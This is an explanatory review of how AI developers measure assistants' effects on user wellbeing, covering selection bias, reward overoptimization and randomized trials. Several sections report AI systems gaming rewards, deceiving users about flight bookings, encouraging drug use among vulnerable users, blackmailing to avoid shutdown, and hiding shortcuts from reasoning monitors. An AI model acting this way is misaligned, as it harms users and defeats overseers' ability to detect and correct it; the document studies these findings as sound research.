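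The method requires stronger evidence as the history of earlier rounds grows. With eight candidates per round and a total error risk of 5%, the test of each first-round candidate may have a false-alarm probability of at most about 1 in 640. By the tenth round, after three acceptances, the limit is about 1 in 15 billion. But the smallest improvement the test can reliably detect grows by only about 84%, because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of the limit's inverse.

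### Ten versions of an assistant

A developer can run a stored set of benchmark questions on any new model, but it can't reuse stored wellbeing survey answers this way, because they came from people who used an older version. Unless it relies on a model that predicts survey answers from conversations, it needs a new trial for every new version. If the developer recruits new people for each trial and, as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires, finishes the version before collecting their answers, the version can't have adapted to chance features of the sample. But choosing the best of several versions still overstates the chosen version's effect, as Sun and colleagues note.

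Suppose a developer tests ten versions whose true effects on wellbeing average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.05, in units of the standard deviation of individual users' answers. Each version goes to 800 users, with 800 others as its comparison group, so the standard error of each measured effect is √(1/800 + 1/800) = 0.05. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true effects, the measured effects have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.071. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the version with the highest measured effect shows about 0.109 on average. Half of the variance in the measured effects is error, so that version's true effect averages only 0.054.

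A second survey with new users would correct the estimate to about 0.054, but the chosen version might still not be the best of the ten. The truly best version has an average effect of 0.077, and the version chosen from the first survey is often a different one.

Now suppose each version also has its own bias. For example, one version's cheerful style might make people answer questionnaires more cheerfully without improving their lives. If these biases also have a standard deviation of 0.05 and are independent of everything else, the measured effects have a standard deviation of √3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.087. The winner's measured effect is 0.133, and survey error, bias and true effect each contribute a third of it.

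| Survey | Winner's first score | Score with new users | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| With survey error only | 0.109 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| With survey error and bias | 0.133 | 0.089 | 0.044 |
| With bias only (unlimited users) | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.054 |

The new users see the same cheerful style, so their answers have the same bias. The second survey removes the survey error but still shows twice the true effect. Even with unlimited users, both surveys would show 0.109, and the developer would have no reason to doubt them, although half of the apparent benefit would be false.

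The example shows two separate ways a score can mislead. Sampling error is the difference between a sample's score and the score the whole population would give. Construct drift is a change in the relationship between the population's score and the construct it is meant to measure, such as how lonely people really are. Testing on new respondents corrects for overfitting to sampling error, but it can't reveal construct drift. A different measure, such as how often people see their friends, would on average show the winner's true effect of 0.044, provided its biases were unrelated to the questionnaire's.

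Drift can also accumulate when every sample is new. If the developer builds ten more versions around each winner, with the same spread of effects and biases, five rounds will produce a true gain of 0.22, but new users will report a gain of 0.44. The ratio of reported to true gain rises if real improvements become harder to find. If the spread of true effects fell to 0.02 while the other two spreads stayed at 0.05, a round's winner would have a true gain of only 0.008, but new users would report 0.061.

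### Why live users break the assumptions

The bounds and the example both assume that the people surveyed and the people who will use the assistant come from the same, unchanging population. The blog post *train test split* (2025) describes the computer scientist Ben Recht's distinction between two kinds of overfitting. Adaptive overfitting comes from looking at the test data too often and shows up on new data of the same kind, while contextual overfitting appears when the new data differ from the old.

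An assistant's users differ from month to month. Students arrive in September, and people may feel lower in winter. A comparison group that answers at the same time cancels out any change that affects both groups equally, but it can't show whether the version's effect will last. Jokes might help in the first month and irritate by the sixth, or help current users but not those who join after a launch in another country.

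The theory also assumes that respondents are independent. If an assistant encourages one user to call a friend who is in the comparison group, both become less lonely, and the survey understates the benefit. If it keeps that user at home, the friend loses company too, and the survey understates the harm. Recruiting more people of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

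Missing answers, which were common in Anthropic's follow-up survey, are a further problem. If a new version makes a tenth of its users one point lonelier and leaves the rest unchanged, the average harm is 0.1 points. But if everyone it harmed stops using the app and ignores the survey, the measured harm is zero, and it will be zero in every later sample for the same reason.

Companies would also find it hard to keep the sample out of development. The guarantee that Sun and colleagues prove holds only if the test data play no part in building the system and the developer learns about them only through accept-or-reject decisions. At an AI company, the people who answer the wellbeing survey may also provide the thumbs-up ratings that train the assistant and the transcripts that staff read. The team could then adapt the assistant to these users without seeing their survey answers.

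Finally, users may come to understand the questions differently. After a year of evening chats, someone with the same number of friends as before may report less loneliness because they now count the assistant as a companion. A new sample of long-term users would show the same shift. To detect it, the developer would have to ask some of them whom they had in mind when they answered.

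## Experiments that optimize one measure and check another

A developer that trains on a loneliness survey can't directly observe how far the score has drifted from its users' real loneliness, because it has no perfect measure of loneliness to compare the score with. Researchers can avoid this problem in experiments by optimizing an AI system on one measure, keeping a second measure out of the optimization, and recording whether the two move together.

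### A proxy reward and a gold reward

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Collecting as many human judgments as they needed would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. This model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model on a proxy's score and tracked the gold score. As the proxy score kept rising, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

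Gao and colleagues tried two methods of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is used. This leaves the model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning changes it. For both methods, they measured how far the optimized responses had moved from the original ones using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the responses that users would now get, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. If a model gave only a tenth of its former responses, each ten times as often as before, the KL divergence would be log 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

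With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimization reduces it. Both depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Beyond that point, the optimized model has a lower gold score than the original, even though its proxy score is at its highest yet. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

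Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than guessing. A penalty for moving away from the original model, a common safeguard, had the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. They also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, covering the same distance d in k rounds and retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons for each round adds βd log k to the final gold score. For a wellbeing survey, each round could take months.

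Overoptimization also occurs in some newer methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's comparisons as the gold measure for these methods and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted them too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In a simplified model, they prove that

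gain in gold score ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true quality among responses, and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this ceiling. A scaling law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. More data helps surprisingly little. Even with p = 1, the logarithm is 9.9 for 10,000 comparisons and 14.5 for a million, so a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only 21%.

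These results apply fairly well to one part of training on a survey. The reward model that predicts survey answers from conversations would be the proxy, and users' actual answers would be the gold measure. The developer should expect predicted answers to keep improving after actual answers have begun to get worse, and it could detect this by surveying users whose answers it had not trained on.

The experiments treat the gold score as correct by definition, so they can't show how well survey answers reflect people's lives. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, because human labels can also differ from what people actually want. Aouad and colleagues allow for random noise in the comparisons, but their model doesn't account for a bias that all respondents share, such as the effect of a cheerful style on survey answers.

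### Choosing one of ten versions

Best-of-n sampling has an exact formula for KL divergence, which helps to show how strongly a developer optimizes when it picks one of several finished versions of an assistant. Suppose all the responses a model might give are ranked by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single random response is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n random responses has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at rank u, and log u averages −1/n for it. The average logarithm of the density is therefore

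KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

The same formula applies to a developer that produces ten versions by the same process and releases the one with the best survey result, as in the earlier example. The KL divergence is then at most 1.4 nats, and lower if chance in the survey results affects the choice. This is the total for everything the released version will ever write, because the developer chooses only once. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes response probabilities for every prompt, so researchers report its KL divergence per response.

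The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ is never larger than n, so choosing the best of n versions can make any property of the released version at most n times as likely. If one in a thousand candidate versions manipulated lonely users, choosing the best of ten would release such a version at most one time in a hundred, even if manipulative versions always scored highest on the survey. Training on the score has no such limit, and enough of it could turn a response that the original model gave once in a million conversations into its normal response.

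A single A/B test exerts hardly any optimization pressure. It gives the developer about one bit of information, whether to release the new version or keep the old one, and choosing the better of two versions can at most double the chance of any property. This is a good reason not to treat an occasional launch decision as if it were training.

The argument gets weaker if a company tests continually. If each set of ten versions builds on the last winner, every round can multiply the odds of a given property by up to ten, so the limit after five rounds is a factor of 100,000. Real selection will rarely come near that limit, but it is too high to be very reassuring. The argument also applies only to what the test itself adds. If training on approval signals has already made all the candidates flattering, an A/B test that relies on similar signals won't remove the flattery, as with the GPT-4o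 update that OpenAI withdrew.

Nats are also an unreliable unit for comparing selection with training. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and they warn against comparing methods this way. A model can change a lot in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behavior. When they compared the methods by how much the proxy score rose, the relationship between proxy and gold scores looked similar for both, and reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score before that score began to fall. A developer might therefore judge its risk by how much its choices have raised the survey score in total, whichever method it used.

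### Training on heart reactions

Meta has trained an assistant on reactions from its users and tested the result on them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used as its training signal the heart that people can add to a response from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of responses get one. Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. People who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point larger share of responses on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week. The same difference in thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds.

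The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses, a tenth of which had received hearts, to predict whether a response would get a heart. They first checked it on ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not optimized for hearts. Across these versions, the average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests. Han and colleagues concluded that Meta could use the predictions, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less.

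Meta then used the reward model in training, together with one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3). Three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses, and the relevant reward model picked the best one for the update. By the formula above, one such choice amounts to only 0.64 nats. Training ran for about 10,000 steps with 128 examples each, which shows how repeated weak selection adds up to strong training.

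| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million responses | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is well beyond what chance would explain. The 9.7% increase is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 19%, and that may be too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many.

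Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained on hearts. Helpfulness and safety both had weight in training, so neither was a held-out measure. They still fell because a larger share of the training effort went to hearts. The multitask model from economics predicts this effect when one task gets a larger reward, although in Meta's case the other tasks were still in the evaluation.

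The goodbyes are the clearest example of a model exploiting the signal. People often give a heart when they finish a conversation, and messages in the training data that contained "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts began to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, sometimes in several responses in a row. The reward model also gave a high score to a response that answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many responses with a question.

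The heart count was rising, so it could not have revealed this habit. The researchers noticed it by reading conversations, then counted how often one word appeared. The correlation of 0.95 did not predict the habit either, because it was measured on versions that had no incentive to say goodbye to get hearts.

Nobody measured wellbeing in this study. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where an assistant's effect on people's lives may matter most, but that effect could have been good or bad. More cheerful responses might comfort people or keep them from looking for better help. Even the needless goodbyes might have helped if they sent people back to their friends, since ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely.

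The study is therefore strong evidence that training on a user signal can raise that signal in a real product while making other things worse. It is weaker evidence about surveys, which are harder to exploit with a single phrase but also harder to predict. Han and colleagues note that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to model than hearts. A reward model for life satisfaction would probably make larger errors, and the model trained on it would have more to exploit.

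### Harm to two percent of users

Anyone who read enough conversations from Meta's experiment could notice the goodbyes, but a flaw that affects only a few people is harder to find. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied such flaws in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using simulated users because an experiment could have harmed real people. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that another language model gave in the users' place.

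In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to a drug. In another, they asked the chatbot to book a flight, and the booking tool failed. When all the users gave ratings that the model could exploit, it soon learned to encourage the drug use and to say it had booked flights when it hadn't.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic. Most simulated users now gave good ratings to sound advice, and only 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful plans. Their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model learned to recognize these users and encourage their plans, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. It continued to give everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently was the best strategy for earning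 good ratings because each group got the response it rewarded.

Williams and colleagues tested their models on two benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one for toxic language. Even models trained on users who all gave exploitable ratings often scored no worse than the original. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference from the original. This is expected, because the benchmark questions did not contain the cues that set off the harmful behavior. To detect it, the test would have had to include a dependent user with a harmful plan.

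Attempts to prevent the behavior sometimes made it harder to find. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful therapy responses. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better. In the booking setting, however, it led the chatbot to stop lying about flights and instead talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. A judge model could recognize open encouragement of drug use but often missed this kind of steering.

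An average over all users can hide such harm too. Suppose a wellbeing score has a standard deviation of one point, and a new version lowers it by a full point for 2% of users. The average falls by 0.02 points. The developer would need about 39,000 people in each group of its trial to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If everyone else gained 0.03 points, the average would rise slightly.

The same harm would be obvious in a survey of just the vulnerable users, even with only 16 people in each group. A random sample of 1,600 would include about 16 such users, so the trial could be far smaller if the developer knew who they were. Before the trial, the developer could ask people how much they depend on the assistant and decide to report the results for the most dependent users separately.

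It is uncertain whether a survey reward would lead to the same targeting. Targeting is possible with a survey because the person who gives the score is also the person the assistant is talking to, whereas the model usually has no information about a paid rater. But much of the exploitable feedback in these experiments came from users who were happy with an answer at the time and would be worse off later. Someone whom the assistant had encouraged to take drugs might well report a worse life in a survey three months later, and a reward based on that answer would discourage the assistant's behavior. Delay also makes training harder. When Williams and colleagues tried to train over as many as ten steps of conversation, training became unstable.

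The result also depends partly on the assumption that some users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves. The researchers wrote these vulnerable users into the simulation, and nobody knows how many real users would act this way. The study shows that a training process can find such users if they exist, even if there are very few of them, and that general benchmarks may miss the resulting behavior. The same kinds of harmful behavior also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters, so they were not limited to one small model.

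### Training on cases that resemble the test

The benchmarks in that study failed because they were too far from the harmful conversations, but a test can also fail because it is too close to the training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried to correct a fault in its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, the models sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

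Anthropic first trained a model on scenarios similar to those in the test. It generated tens of thousands of stories in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept examples in which the AI resisted. Training on about 10,000 of these reduced misbehavior on the test only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

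The training almost eliminated the misaligned behavior on the test, but it did not improve results on Anthropic's separate automated assessment, which looked for misaligned behavior in a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it reduces "our ability to detect misalignment" while leaving most of the misalignment in place. Results from the released models are consistent with this. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios but not Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

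New test scenarios of the same kind as the training data would not have revealed this, so the developer needed a different kind of test.

Anthropic got better results by training on "difficult advice" data, in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These conversations are unlike the blackmail test, yet about 3 million tokens of them (a token is a word or part of one) improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the test. The model trained on this data also had the best overall result for misaligned behavior on the separate assessment. The quality of the advice mattered too, since the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely.

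This supports both sides of the argument over wellbeing data. It shows that training can improve a held-out measure without using it, as a developer would hope if it trained on good advice and kept the survey aside. Without the held-out measure, the two kinds of training would have looked equally good. But Anthropic did train on the problem it cared about, and this worked when the data was well made. Someone who favors training on wellbeing could reasonably argue that the first attempts failed because the examples were poor and narrow.

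The comparison with surveys is limited because both of Anthropic's measures graded an AI's behavior in artificial situations, and neither measured how people's lives were going. The result applies most directly to behavioral evaluations of wellbeing. If a developer trains an assistant on simulated conversations with people in distress and then tests it on more of them, a large improvement could mean as little as the drop in blackmail did. The same doubt applies to the improvement that OpenAI reported in its responses to distressed users.

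### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers can also check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. A model that plans to cheat on a task often writes the plan down. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally made this check a training target by applying a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's reasoning as well as its work. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

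Over the course of training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26%. Anyone who monitored only those words would have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating much less. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, that share stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

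This was one small training run that Google did not use for any product, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But a model penalized for mentioning a shortcut can avoid the penalty more easily by not mentioning it than by doing the task honestly. Google could tell which had happened only because it had a second measure, the solutions themselves.

A model's written reasoning can mislead even when training doesn't penalize it. Williams and colleagues asked one of their models to write out its reasoning, which had played no part in its training. When the model encouraged users to do something harmful, it almost always justified this by appealing to their wellbeing. Staff who read this reasoning to check whether the model cared about its users would have found plenty of reassuring but misleading text.

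For a wellbeing audit, conversation transcripts are the closest equivalent to written reasoning. A developer whose survey shows that users have become lonelier will probably read transcripts to find out why. If it has also trained the assistant to avoid conversations in which people say they are lonely, the assistant may have learned to change the subject when loneliness comes up. The users would be as lonely as before, but the transcripts would contain less evidence of it. To keep the survey useful, the developer would also have to exclude from training at least some of the evidence it needs to explain a bad result.

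## What wellbeing studies detect that user approval misses

A developer that holds a wellbeing survey out of training gives up a signal its assistant could have learned from. This is worth doing only if wellbeing surveys reveal problems that thumbs-up ratings miss. Several recent studies followed AI users for weeks, and a few also asked them how much they liked the AI, so we can compare the two kinds of measure.

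### Four weeks with a warmer model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and acted as though they wanted to be the user's friend. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version each for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

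After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. Over the month, they rated the warm versions 5.4 points more likeable and 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones. They also answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the month. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones had no detectable effect on these answers. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

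A developer that relied on user ratings would have released a warm version without improving its users' wellbeing. The wellbeing questionnaires would not have given it a reason to reject that version, but the questions about attachment gave a reason for concern. People with a warm version were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were also 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

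First impressions were a poor guide even to later approval. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Developers that train on ratings of single conversations are mostly using ratings from when warmth is most appealing.

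Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British politics. Emotional conversations made the model 3.9 points more likeable at the first session and 2.1 points more likeable over the whole month. By the end, however, the emotional group had slightly worse emotional health than the politics group, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). Approval and wellbeing did differ in opposite directions here, although the difference in wellbeing was very small. That difference may reflect a missed benefit more than a harm. Compared with people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies.

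Developers may learn more by asking users whether a response helped than by asking whether they liked it. Participants rated emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful than political ones, which is consistent with the wellbeing result. They also saw no difference in helpfulness between the warm and cold versions.

Asking people how they feel right after a conversation is not enough to measure their wellbeing. People who talked to a warm version of the AI reported a mood 2.5 points more positive immediately afterward than people who talked to a cold one, but this difference shrank over the month and never appeared in the questionnaires on emotional health.

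### Flattery and advice

People who ask for advice about a quarrel often hope to hear that they were right. Chatbots tend to tell them so, even when the user describes harmful or illegal behavior, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), which reports on a study in *Science* led by Myra Cheng. An earlier version of the paper, from October 2025, describes two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a less flattering one.

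The flattering model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If making up would have been good for them, their approval was misleading. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites this research as evidence that flattering advice can affect how people feel about their relationships. The researchers asked about intentions immediately after the conversation, so the experiments don't show what happened to the relationships themselves.

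In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in the UK for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, since a chat about hobbies can also produce suggestions. More than 60% followed the advice even when it had high stakes.

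The advice also looked safe. The researchers used a second model to block harmful messages, and after reviewing the blocked ones, they judged only 0.09% of all GPT-4o's messages potentially harmful. At the follow-up, though, the people who had received advice were no better off than the control group. A company that saw only the earlier figures would probably count the product as a success.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported lower wellbeing than those who had talked about hobbies, but this difference later disappeared. A developer that surveyed them right away would have concluded that advice harms people, though discussing a problem may just be less pleasant than discussing a hobby.

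Participants were more likely to follow GPT-4o's advice when it had access to personal details about them (77.7% versus 73.6%), and they also reported higher wellbeing at the follow-up. So users' willingness to act on an answer isn't always a misleading signal. Luettgau and colleagues also had no group that went without a conversation, so both kinds of conversation could have helped people equally, or neither could have helped at all.

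### Time with the assistant

In a four-week trial, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or through one of two voice modes, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The MIT Media Lab reports that brief use of voice was associated with better wellbeing than text, but long daily use was associated with worse wellbeing. People who spent more time with ChatGPT also tended to be lonelier and to socialize less.

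The trial randomly assigned the voice mode and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk. Lonely people may have talked more, so the trial can't establish that long use made anyone lonely. Its main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. None of these is a rating of ChatGPT's answers, so they can't show whether user approval would have conflicted with the wellbeing results.

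Zhao and colleagues solved the first of these problems by randomizing AI use. In their trial, the two-week break from AI assistants lowered loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and the estimated effect was larger, 0.16, two weeks after the break ended. Those who took the break also met people in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more social support (0.10). Their emotional state and general psychological wellbeing did not detectably change, so a developer that used only a broad wellbeing questionnaire would have missed the other effects.

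The trial did not compare these results with ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day by choice, so they presumably found it useful. But a thumbs-up for a good recipe would not have shown that they had stopped asking a relative for recipes.

The participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the control group. Either fact could have influenced their answers. The trial also compared having an assistant with not having one. To learn whether a new version makes people lonelier than the old one, a developer would have to randomly assign users to the two versions.

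### Thumbs-up ratings before and after regret

Real conversations can show how approval changes once people act on what an assistant told them. Anthropic searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for three ways an assistant might undermine a user's judgment: confirming false beliefs, replacing the user's values with its own judgments, or taking over personal decisions, for example by writing a breakup message that the user sends unchanged. Severe potential for these problems was rare, at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

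Anthropic ran the same analysis on a separate set of conversations that users had rated. For all three problems, conversations with moderate or severe potential to undermine judgment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The share fell below the baseline when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted against their own values or judgment. But users who adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated their conversations favorably.

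*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the full paper, describes users who sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then soon came back to say that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Others came to believe that the police or intelligence services were watching them. Some of the users with false beliefs ended relationships or moved home, and most expressed no regret. The paper reports signs that users had adopted or acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never return to the conversation to say so.

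Waiting therefore made approval a better measure of bad decisions, but not of false beliefs. A survey of life satisfaction might fail in the same way. If an assistant has convinced a user that he is a prophet, he may report that his life has never had more meaning. To detect this harm, a developer would need evidence that doesn't depend on the user's view, such as whether he still has his job or sees his family.

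The ratings are limited evidence because people who press the buttons may differ from those who don't, and they tend to press them after unusually good or bad conversations. But the same preference can get into training through a reward model. Anthropic tested one it had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses, and The Decoder reports that it sometimes scored a response that could undermine a user's judgment higher than an available alternative that lacked this potential.

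### What a survey without a control group can show

Anthropic's survey of Claude users, published in December 2026, measured four aspects of wellbeing: life satisfaction, relationships, sense of capability, and how well people felt they knew their own minds. Only capability changed significantly between March and September, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Huxiu's Chinese-language account of the study, *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), reports that the largest drop, 0.12 points, was in people's agreement that they kept gaining knowledge and skills.

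People's opinions of AI reflected little of this. Anthropic had Claude score the attitudes participants expressed in interviews, and Claude rated 80% as positive and about 6% as negative. In interviews about skills, 80% of participants named at least one skill they had improved or acquired.

Since the survey had no control group, the decline may have had other causes. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which could explain why the youngest group's sense of capability fell three times as much as the average. A weak job market or news about what AI can do could also lower people's confidence, whether or not they use AI. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in how much people used Claude explained the drop.

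The same uncertainty applies to the three scores that stayed level. If life satisfaction was falling among similar people who didn't use Claude, a level score would mean Claude had helped. If it was rising among them, Claude might have done harm. Surveying non-users in the same months would have shown the general trend, but people who choose not to use an assistant differ from those who do in many other ways.

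Correlations between AI use and wellbeing are equally hard to interpret. In Anthropic's data, how long and how often people used Claude's chat app had almost no relationship with any of the four scores. People who said they used AI deliberately and could control their use had higher scores, with correlations from 0.17 for life satisfaction to 0.36 for knowing their own minds. But *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* linked greater AI use to 29% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms.

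These findings can both be true, because Anthropic compared Claude users with each other and the American survey compared AI users with non-users. Neither comparison shows cause and effect. Depressed people may turn to chatbots for company, and people who are sure of what they want may find it easier to close the app.

The survey's questions about capability could also have missed a real loss of skill, because Anthropic did not test anyone's skills. Huxiu reports that people who had handed a skill over to AI, or said that one had faded, did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. Anthropic suggests that people may count what they can do with AI as their own ability. A programmer who can no longer write code alone but still finishes every project might give the same rating as before.

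Zhao and colleagues offer some experimental evidence on the same question. Two weeks after their trial ended, the people who had given up AI for longer felt more competent than the control group, by 0.18 standard deviations. This fits the idea that using AI can weaken people's sense of capability. But the difference had not been significant when the two weeks of abstinence ended, so the result needs to be confirmed in another trial.

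### How many users a trial needs

A developer that compares two versions of its assistant has to decide how many people to survey. Suppose each version goes to n users, and δ is the true difference in average wellbeing, in standard deviations of individual users' scores. The standard error of the measured difference is √(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting the effect with the usual 5% significance test, δ has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. This gives

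n = 2 × 2.8² / δ² ≈ 15.7 / δ²

To detect a change of 0.05 standard deviations, a developer therefore needs about 6,300 users in each group. If it also surveys users beforehand, it can subtract the part of each user's later answer that their earlier answer predicts. If the two surveys had a correlation of 0.7, about 3,200 users per group would be enough.

A change of 0.05 would mean little to any one person but might matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of users. The studies so far could not reliably detect a change that small. The table gives the smallest effect that each had an 80% chance of detecting. The first two figures are calculated from the published results. The others are calculated from the sample sizes, assuming equal groups and no adjustment for earlier answers, so those trials may have been able to detect somewhat smaller effects.

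| Comparison | People in the study | Smallest effect reliably detected (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and cold versions, emotional health (Kirk and colleagues) | 2,028 | 0.07 |
| Two weeks and one day without AI, loneliness (Zhao and colleagues) | 625 | 0.13 |
| Advice and hobbies (Luettgau and colleagues) | 2,302 | 0.19 |
| One ChatGPT mode and another (OpenAI and MIT) | 981 | 0.22 |
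| Anthropic's follow-up group, if half had been a random control group | 624 | 0.22 |

The study found no lasting benefit from advice, but only about one participant in nine was in the control group, so it could easily have missed a lasting gain or loss of 0.1 standard deviations.

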